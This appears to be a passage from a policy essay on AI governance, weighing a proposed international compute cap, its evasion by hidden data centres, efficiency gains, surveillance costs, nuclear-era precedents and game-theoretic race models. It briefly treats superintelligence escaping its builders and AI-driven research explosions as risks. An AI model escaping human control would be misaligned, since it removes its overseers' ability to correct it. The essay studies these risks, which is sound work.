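Developers could evade the controls by hiding a data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, despite American export rules.

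On the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days but would need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁷. A site with 100,000 could reach 10²⁷ in about four months. The best reply to this objection is therefore that the sites large enough to be dangerous are also the ones satellites and power records are most likely to reveal. But a cheat might split the work among many small sites. Barnett reports that leading companies are still publishing research on how to do this efficiently, and the draft would ban such research for that reason.

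The third premise, that the leading states would bind themselves, is harder to defend. The governing council in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Inspecting a suspected secret site would need the council's consent, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country gather its own intelligence and by offering asylum to whistleblowers, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious. Even so, the agreement would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries best able to break it.

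A pause in development might become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival that is six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the rival could train faster if it cheated. Catching up with the leader's frozen models would take the rival 12 months of secret work at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, both countries need more monitoring, until the burden outweighs the benefit of the pause for one of them.

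In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it would make cooperation unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed national interests and an assumed doubling of compute every six months, so they are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible and is a good reason to restrict the supply of new chips as well as their use. The MIRI draft would allow this by letting the council limit how many AI chips factories make each year.

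### How long a compute cap lasts

The fourth premise runs into a more basic problem. Because efficiency keeps improving, a fixed cap on compute allows more capable models every year.

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach today, and that governments cap training at 10²⁴. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so this would be a capability near or slightly beyond the frontier. The cap allows a thousandth of the compute required. If the requirement halves every eight months, the cap lasts for

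months = 8 × log₂(10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁴) ≈ 8 × 10 = 80.

After ten halvings, or just under seven years, a developer could reach the dangerous capability with a legal training run. The figures for the capability and the cap are illustrative, but the eight-month halving time comes from a 2024 estimate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites.

More recent estimates put the rate much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from early 2026, gives a best guess that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it might be 60-fold. The table shows what each rate would mean for the same thousandfold cap.

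| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Halving time | How long the cap lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 120 months |
| 2.8-fold (the example above) | 8 months | 80 months |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 36 months |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.1 months | 21 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI's estimate) | 2 months | 20 months |

On Epoch AI's best guess, the cap would last three years instead of nearly seven. By then, the hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the capability in 12 days, rather than the decades it would need today.

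These estimates are uncertain because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, and a model can do better on tests than in real work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

A cap may also slow the gains in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. By Epoch AI's account, it was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, and would exceed 20,000-fold at 10²³ if the trend continued. Much of the apparently steady invention may therefore come from using a few good ideas at ever larger scales. If so, efficiency gains would slow once training runs stopped growing, and the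 cap would last longer than the table suggests.

Relying on this would be risky. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large training runs because their employers were paying for such runs. Under a cap, the same researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that worked well at small scale.

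Developers could also train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI describes an early case in which the smaller model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The MIRI draft would leave today's large models running, so they could still produce training data for small ones unless inspectors kept distillation off the list of approved techniques.

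This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats research restrictions as a second pillar of the agreement, because progress in data and algorithms would continue if governments controlled only chips. Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some research restrictions.

Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady gains. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Another discovery of that size would use up nearly three of the cap's ten halvings, perhaps with little warning. A new approach to AI that needed few chips could make the cap irrelevant.

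The halt is meant to last for decades if necessary. For a thousandfold cap to last 30 years, the research limits would have to stretch the halving time to about three years, holding efficiency gains to about 26% a year. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is far above that. The council could instead keep lowering the cap, but inspectors would then have to track smaller and smaller clusters.

Progress could also speed up if AI takes over the research. Tadepalli models a case in which the number of human researchers and the compute available to AI researchers both stay fixed. In 49% of the simulations, software improvements alone were enough for an intelligence explosion. Rules for human researchers would do little about this. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues concentrated on training and hoped to leave ordinary use mostly alone, because they judged that existing models probably couldn't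 speed up AI research substantially. Now that AI agents do much of the engineering, an agreement would also have to monitor what existing models are doing, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more intrusive and less reliable.

### Lost medical and scientific benefits

A halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues concede this and try to limit the loss. Under their draft, people could keep using existing models, and research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, would remain legal. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for work it considered safe.

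These exceptions would protect many specialised tools. They would be less useful to someone who expects the greatest benefits from general systems that can read a whole scientific literature, form a hypothesis and design the experiment. The draft forbids better systems of that kind, so some people would die of diseases that a more capable AI might have helped to cure.

The best reply is that a halt postpones the benefits, whereas extinction would lose them for good. The strength of this reply depends on the size of the risk and the length of the halt. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of extinction, the figure Scher and colleagues use, and that a halt would remove all of it. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would save an expected 800 million lives. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths from the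 day it arrived, a halt of more than about 13 years would lose more lives than it saved. If it could prevent a tenth of them, the halt could last more than 130 years before that happened.

This calculation is crude, but it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks the risk is 1%, or that a halt would remove only a tenth of it, should accept a halt only a tenth as long. Counting future generations would favour a much longer halt, because extinction would prevent them from living. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of existing AI, which the draft would largely preserve.

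The non-proliferation policy in *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't try to stop superintelligence, so it would restrict development and research less than controls that do. It would let companies keep improving their models and would give approved scientists access to dangerous capabilities that the public could not use.

### Surveillance powers

Controls this strict would give governments new powers over science. Under the MIRI draft, officials from the United States and China could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Governments would punish people for prohibited research, and the ban would also cover teaching or publishing it. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics.

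Nuclear secrecy offers a precedent in American law for banning the publication of AI research, but not a secure one. Since 1946, the law has treated information about how to make nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech. It might have done so after the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case. A ban on publishing AI research would probably be challenged on the same grounds.

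Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power with little public oversight. This argument should matter to people who think superintelligence is close, but those who think it is far off or impossible would be accepting real surveillance to prevent a tyranny they don't expect.

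A stronger reply is that the surveillance could be narrow. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development, and very few private individuals own more than 16 H100s. But the surveillance would stay narrow only while efficiency gains were slow. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below two chips after one year, and to a fraction of a chip after two, to give the same protection. Inspectors would soon want to check home computers, which Scher and colleagues say would be wrong to monitor. The research limits are probably the most intrusive part of the draft for scientists, but without them the chip controls would eventually extend to everyone else.

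## How government attention could speed development

The political will for such controls does not yet exist, and the warnings meant to create it could instead lead a government to start building superintelligence, or to build it faster. This is the attention effect, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. The government learns something from the warning that it did not already know.
2. It concludes that it needs the technology itself.
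3. It adds money, people or secrecy that it would not have added otherwise.
4. The added effort speeds development by more than any restraint the warning produces slows it.

A warning can therefore attract a lot of official interest and still do little harm, if the government would have started a programme anyway or if the programme fails. The usual example of a harmful warning is Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which popular histories treat as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb.

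### Szilárd and the Einstein letter

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could make an atom release two, and each of those could do the same to another atom, the energy released would grow exponentially. He knew of no atom that behaved this way, but in 1934 he took out a secret patent on the idea. Katja Grace, whose study is summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), could not establish whether Szilárd wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, and she thinks the patent did neither. According to Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian thinks that Szilárd was hoping for British research money and that officials had some reason to take him for a crank; nobody could yet show them that the danger was real.

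In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. Szilárd saw that fission might supply his chain reaction and asked other physicists not to publish on it. American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and in April 1939 his team published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German scientists held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a secret project straight afterwards, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Grace concludes that the French paper led several powers to start weapons programmes, though Joliot-Curie was only reporting a result, not warning anyone.

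Some of Szilárd's secrecy did work. He persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold results on graphite, which slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement, and they never found their mistake. But Soviet physicists published a correct account in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Governments can miss useful information even when it is public, which is one reason a direct warning might matter.

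After failing to keep the subject quiet, Szilárd tried to alert his own side by helping Einstein write to Roosevelt in August 1939. Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. He believed Germany was supporting the research and said the United States should do the same. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented the letter on 11 October. *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, an account from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, describes Roosevelt as noncommittal that day but convinced by breakfast the next morning, because he would not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon.

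After the warning, Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards, but very little money followed at first. The government's first outlay was $6,000 in February 1940, according to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Ord estimates that the US spent $15 million over roughly three years of minor commitment, which ended in September 1942, and $1.8 billion over the next three.

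### The British findings of 1941

In mid-1941, American officials still doubted that an atomic bomb would be ready in time for the war. Scientists who reviewed the question in May thought a bomb impossible before 1945, and reviewers in July could promise no immediate applications. A few days after the July review, Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research for Roosevelt, received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a British group studying whether a bomb was feasible. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily, would be enough for a bomb. It thought existing aircraft could carry the bomb, which could be ready in about two years.

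Bush took these findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to move as fast as possible, but not to start production without permission. In March 1942, with the country at war, Roosevelt wrote that time was "very much of the essence". The army took over the project that summer.

Accounts differ on how the British persuaded Bush. According to the Energy Department's history, the draft arrived through an American liaison office in London. Wellerstein and Ord give more weight to the fact that Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, came to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and spent the visit winning over influential Americans. If that version is right, the committee created in response to Einstein's letter was an obstacle to the bomb for part of 1941.

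Wellerstein told Grace that the timetable would probably have been much the same without the letter, because the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into fission and some other agency would have set up a similar committee. Grace's own study also found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* sets out the opposite case, that without the letter there might have been no nuclear weapons, or none as early as mid-1945. Wellerstein allows that the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. Saving even a few months would have mattered, since the first test came only a month before Japan surrendered. But it seems unlikely that such a slow committee saved months, and Wellerstein's view fits the spending figures better.

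The Manhattan Project did begin with a warning from scientists, but a less famous one. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain who feared a Nazi bomb, calculated that an atomic bomb would take a pound or two of uranium-235 instead of the tons that others had assumed. They sent the government a secret memorandum, which led to the MAUD Committee.

Frisch and Peierls had estimates that officials could act on, whereas Einstein could offer only a possibility. The MAUD committee later estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times as much. Ord explains why such estimates matter by comparing governments to bidders in an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid but only the winner gets the prize. A government that doesn't know whether a bomb will cost millions or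 billions, or whether it can work at all, may spend a fortune for nothing. Good evidence of feasibility removes much of that risk. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942 and again immediately after Hiroshima.

If the United States legally designated superintelligence a weapon of mass destruction, foreign intelligence services could take it as a sign that American officials had seen something in a laboratory that they weren't making public. Soviet scientists drew a similar inference in 1940, when they guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because the names of prominent physicists had started to disappear from the journals.

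### Racing a rival that had stopped

Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that fear of Germany was the first motive for building the bomb in both Britain and the United States. The fear was reasonable at first, because Germans had discovered fission and part of a leading Berlin institute was working on uranium. Many Allied scientists thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead.

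They were wrong about how close the race was. By the end of 1942, the Germans had concluded that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built an industry like the American one. Ord calculates that 51% of the American programme's cost came in 1944, after Germany had given up trying to build a bomb.

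The project's secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. Its leaders could not tell military intelligence anything about atomic energy, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes, so American spies had little idea what to look for in Germany.

The Manhattan Project also continued after some of its scientists learned that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, heard the news towards the end of 1944 and left for Britain on Christmas Eve. Almost none of his colleagues did the same. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that the reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers, and most were content to let somebody else decide how it was used.

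The project's leaders had other purposes by then. Rotblat recalled 40 years later that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had said over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilárd that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. According to Makhijani, officials had discussed Germany as a first target and apparently rejected it as early as May 1943, without the scientists' knowledge. *bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) recounts that the project's publicity staff still played up the race with Germany after Hiroshima, partly because it seemed to justify the work.

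By July 1945 Szilárd was trying to restrain the programme he had lobbied for. That month he and 69 others petitioned President Truman to consider the danger of an arms race, and not to use the bomb before giving Japan full surrender terms and a chance to accept them. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and Truman never received it. Groves later fired many of the signatories. Anyone who plans to get a government's attention first and argue for restraint afterwards could face the same difficulty, because by then the government may have its own experts, budget and reasons to continue.

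Official attention also created an opening for restraint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously considered giving up national control of the bomb, most famously under the Baruch Plan. These proposals, which would normally have seemed naive, failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. At least in those first years, the extra effort far outweighed any restraint.

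### The al-Qaeda memo

One of al-Qaeda's leaders described the attention effect unusually directly, although the group was not a government. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later became its head, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easily people could make them from available materials. A journalist, Alan Cullison, found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul.

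René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen. In November 1997 Cohen, then the US defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people.

American warnings may not have been the original cause of al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced that interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda's structure already included a WMD committee in the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring WMD a religious duty in 1998. Cohen and others may only have steered an existing interest towards germs.

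The programme that followed had a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, went to Europe to look for a dangerous strain of anthrax and for vaccines, found neither, and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree in science. Sufaat worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the man he approached at a microbiology institute refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies first thought, but nothing suggests that it ever produced a usable weapon.

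More money might not have been enough for al-Qaeda to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo was rich and well equipped, yet in 1993 it sprayed Tokyo with a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. Both groups found the work much harder than the public warnings had suggested. Al-Zawahiri became interested in these weapons because they were supposed to be easy to make, so a more accurate warning would probably have tempted him less.

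The memo is good evidence that a warning can arouse an enemy's interest, but weak evidence that interest leads to a weapon. Al-Qaeda lacked nearly everything it needed to build one, which limits the comparison with superintelligence. The American and Chinese governments have money, chips and engineers, so they could do far more with a new idea.

### When governments are already paying attention

People worried about AI were already debating whether government attention would speed development when few officials were thinking about superintelligence. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an early forum post, called for more international cooperation but also reported a friend's objection. If governments took the idea of an AI arms race seriously, the friend argued, they might start racing sooner and leave less time for safety research. The post's writer had two private conversations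 about whether to publish it before doing so. "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power," one commenter wrote. Another suspected that governments would overlook the technology until it was too late, and thought this was worth encouraging.

Some people in the discussion did not think official attention would be bad. In a race between the United States and China, the two main parties might agree on a treaty, while a large number of private developers would find it much harder to coordinate.

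One forum contributor had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI, in case they invested in it and brought it closer. That view changed completely after the public's reception of ChatGPT set off a race among companies. Since the race had begun without governments, the contributor saw less to lose by alerting them, and now wanted officials to have laws and treaties ready to sign if a frightening incident suddenly made a shutdown politically possible.

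This reasoning depends on what a government would do without the warning. Suppose that officials have never heard of superintelligence, and that a warning raises the chance of a crash programme from 10% to 40%. If such a programme would bring superintelligence forward by five years, the warning brings it forward by an expected

(0.40 − 0.10) × 5 = 1.5 years.

Now suppose that officials already know about superintelligence and companies are already racing. The same warning might raise the chance from 60% to 65%, and the programme might save only one year:

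(0.65 − 0.60) × 1 = 0.05 years, or about 18 days.

To make up for the lost time, the warning would have to raise the chance of a five-year halt by 30 percentage points in the first case, but by only one point in the second. The numbers are invented, but the second case looks more like the present, because Washington already restricts exports of advanced chips and an official commission has asked Congress for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

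The history of the atomic bomb suggests that another warning can speed development even when a government already knows about a technology. Roosevelt knew about fission bombs from October 1939 and had a committee on the subject by 1940, but spending rose more than a hundredfold only after the British had persuaded his advisers that a bomb would work in time for the war. Governments may be at a similar stage with superintelligence, with many reports on the subject but little conviction that anyone will build it soon.

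On the other hand, hardly anyone was building a bomb privately in 1940. Companies already spend enormous sums on frontier AI, so a government would probably increase total spending by a much smaller factor than Roosevelt did. It could still give a project first claim on chips and electricity, or exempt it from rules that slow everyone else.

Another forum contributor expected governments to take control of AGI sooner or later, once they saw it as a route to power, and thought the result could be good or bad. Government control would mean fewer projects, and so fewer chances for someone to release a dangerous system or misuse one. But it would also put great power in a few hands, and could turn a contest between companies into one between states with a history of mistrust. The contributor was unsure whether hastening government control would be worthwhile. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues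 for using a national lead to work on safety, puts more trust in whoever holds that power.

### What officials hear

The same contributor distinguished between telling a government what it could do with an AGI it controlled and telling it that nobody may be able to control one. A warning about superintelligence can carry at least three messages, and each gives officials a reason to do something different.

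Telling leaders that a technology is powerful gives them a reason to acquire it and keep it from others. Vannevar Bush drew roughly that lesson from the MAUD report, Britain's 1941 study of the atomic bomb, and Ayman al-Zawahiri drew it from his enemies' warnings about biological weapons.

Governments have a reason to hurry when they are told that a rival is close. In early 1941 the physicist Karl Compton told Vannevar Bush that Germany was undoubtedly making progress and that Lyman Briggs's uranium committee was too slow. Such warnings can easily be wrong because rivals hide their work, and once a programme exists, its managers have little reason to look for evidence that the race is over.

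Only the warning that superintelligence will escape its builder gives a government a reason not to build it. The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. Physicists in both Germany and the United States wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. By some accounts, German leaders doubted the project partly because Werner Heisenberg could not rule this out, and also because labour and materials were short and a bomb would take years. The Americans did the calculations, concluded that it would not happen, and carried on. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence. Experts disagree about whether it would escape, so officials who want to continue can rely on the experts who are less worried.

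Choosing the right message may not be enough, because officials can draw their own conclusions from it. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes an account of a discussion about the risks of an intelligence explosion between the philosopher David Chalmers and cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point. The consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers's audience treated a danger to everyone as a reason to stay ahead. This was one informal conversation, and officials who have spent longer on the subject might answer differently, but a cabinet could plausibly reason the same way.

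Calling superintelligence a weapon makes governments more likely to speed up its development, because the word implies that someone will use it, and officials may fear that a rival will. Campaigners who use the comparison to argue for restraint have to explain separately that the system could act against its owner, which is the claim officials will find hardest to check.

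## When fear of a technology makes states race and when it makes them stop

Whether the West Point audience was right depends on what a rival would do and how bad each outcome would be. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work this out. In the simplest models, governments stop when they fear the technology and race when they fear the rival. A warning about a new superweapon can increase both fears.

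### Arms races, dilemmas and assurance

In an arms race, each rival builds faster because the other is building. Arms races do not always lead to war. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes the statistical evidence as mixed. One study it cites found that short bursts of rapid arming did not make war more likely. Another found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that nuclear build-ups were not.

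A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The other state arms in response, and both end up less secure even if neither wanted to attack. The problem is worse when defensive and offensive preparations look alike, as they often do with AI. A foreign intelligence service can see a new data centre but not what its owner intends to do with it.

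Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game known as the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. Two states in this position would each break a treaty even if certain the other would keep it.

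In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and wants to race only if the other races. Writers on AI also call this a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer restraint. In principle, a treaty between two such states needs no punishments, but each must be confident enough that the other is complying.

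### Is AI competition an arms race?

Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify. Hatz found that many scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy and is not only a weapon. They accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

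Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing that ended the space race, and that leads don't last long because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later. A leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, but these depend on factories and craft knowledge that are hard to copy.

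This is a good argument against expecting to win, but it doesn't show that nobody is racing. The Cold War nuclear build-up had no finish line either, but it was still a race. Superintelligence may also be an exception, since an AI that could rapidly improve itself might put its owner permanently ahead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish and progress would still depend on hardware and electricity. They may be right, but a government that believes it can get permanently ahead will race to do so.

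Charles Ferguson thinks an AI arms race is already under way. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), he points to Ukraine, which makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and relies heavily on AI to choose their targets. He considers arms control nearly hopeless, because every country would have to comply and software and training data are easy to hide. His evidence is about drones and battlefield software, so it supports the narrower claim of an arms race in military AI. It has less bearing on superintelligence, which would take very large data centres to develop with present methods.

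Talk of a race may also help to cause one, as Rendall and colleagues warn. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how AI companies and their investors came to present Chinese AI as a threat to the survival of the West. Political scientists use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. The companies were addressing Washington, but Beijing could hear them too. If Chinese leaders believed that whoever came second in AI would be permanently subjugated, they would have strong reason to catch up, or to stop the Americans by force. Arbel and Tokson likewise think that the race metaphor can create a security dilemma.

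The mechanism is plausible, but Werner's evidence for it is thin. One example is a $47.5 billion chipmaking fund that China announced in May 2024. Werner presents the fund as retaliation for American export controls, and it was the third such fund in a decade, so speeches about superintelligence were probably not its main cause.

### A worked example with two states

Suppose two equally capable states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth −100, and a disaster is worth −1,000 to each. If both hold back, each gets 0.

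If both race, each wins half the time, and the probability of disaster is *d*. If only one races, it is under less pressure to cut corners, so the probability is a lower number, *d′*. The average payoffs are then:

- Both race: −1,000*d* each, because wins and losses cancel out.
- One races alone: 100(1 − *d′*) − 1,000*d′*.
- One holds back alone: −100(1 − *d′*) − 1,000*d′*.

The table shows how the outcome changes with the danger and the stakes. All the numbers are invented, so they illustrate the logic and are not evidence about any real government.

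| Chance of disaster if both race / one races | Value of winning / losing | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 3% | 100 / −100 | 67 | −50 | −127 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% / 15% | 100 / −100 | −65 | −200 | −235 | Assurance game |
| 30% / 20% | 100 / −100 | −120 | −300 | −280 | Holding back is always best |
| 20% / 15% | 200 / −200 | 20 | −200 | −320 | Prisoner's dilemma |

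When the danger is low, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A state that races gets 67 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −50 instead of −127 if its rival also races. Both states therefore race and end up with −50 each, though both would have had 0 by holding back.

At 20% and 15%, a state that raced alone would lose 65 on average, so it would rather hold back if its rival does. If the rival races, the state loses 235 by holding back but only 200 by racing. Each state's choice now depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. Compared with racing, holding back is better by 65 if the rival also holds back and worse by 35 if the rival races, so it is the better choice when the chance that the rival will hold back is above 35%.

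At 30% and 20%, a state should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will race. It will probably lose, but joining the race would increase the danger so much that it is better to lose.

The last row keeps the middle level of danger and doubles the stakes. The payoff for racing alone is now 20, so each state would break an agreement even if it fully trusted the other. The states are no less afraid of a disaster, but the larger prize now outweighs that fear.

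### Raising the danger and raising the prize

These results follow from a general rule. If winning brings a benefit *W* and a disaster does harm *D*, racing against a rival that holds back is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). In the example this threshold is about 9%, and doubling the benefit of winning raises it to about 17%. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same formula. A 10% chance of disaster is enough to make an agreement possible if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

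Calling superintelligence a weapon of mass destruction could change officials' estimates of either *W* or *D*. Officials will raise their estimate of *D*, or of the chance of disaster, if they hear that superintelligence could escape its builder, and this favours restraint. But if they hear only that it is powerful, they will raise *W*, which favours racing. If the label doubled both *W* and *D*, neither the threshold nor the best choice would change.

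The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, so fear of losing cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does make trust harder. If, at 20% and 15%, losing became twice as bad while winning was still worth 100, a state would need to be more than 55% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, instead of 35%. Warnings about Chinese domination could therefore lead even officials with no wish to dominate anyone to start a race.

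### How dangerous a race would be

Several published models assume a race and describe what would make it more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score, its ability minus its precautions, always wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is.

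The model also includes enmity, or how much each team would hate to see another succeed. An enmity of zero means a team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of one means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where teams can differ in ability by up to twice the advantage from dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
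|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages are the chances of disaster. More enmity never makes the race safer, and adding teams usually doesn't either. Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous, because teams that discover they are level with a rival cut corners to get ahead.

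In the model, merging five teams into two cuts the danger from 67% to 42% when everyone's abilities are known and enmity is already high. But if the merger turned a fairly friendly contest between companies into a bitter one between states, the danger would fall only from 45% to 42%. The model therefore gives little support to the hope that nationalising AI in a single project would make it much safer, at least if the government does so in the name of beating a rival.

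The model's largest simplification is that nobody can decline to race, so it can show how dangerous a race would be but not whether states would start one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues relax a different assumption, that the highest score always wins, by adding luck to their model. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Their result on information is less pessimistic than the earlier one. When rivals learn each other's abilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and abandon precautions. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. An official announcement that revealed how close a country was to superintelligence could therefore lower the danger or raise it, depending on how much a narrow lead improved the chance of winning.

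Real governments might not learn much from such an announcement. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two states could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead.

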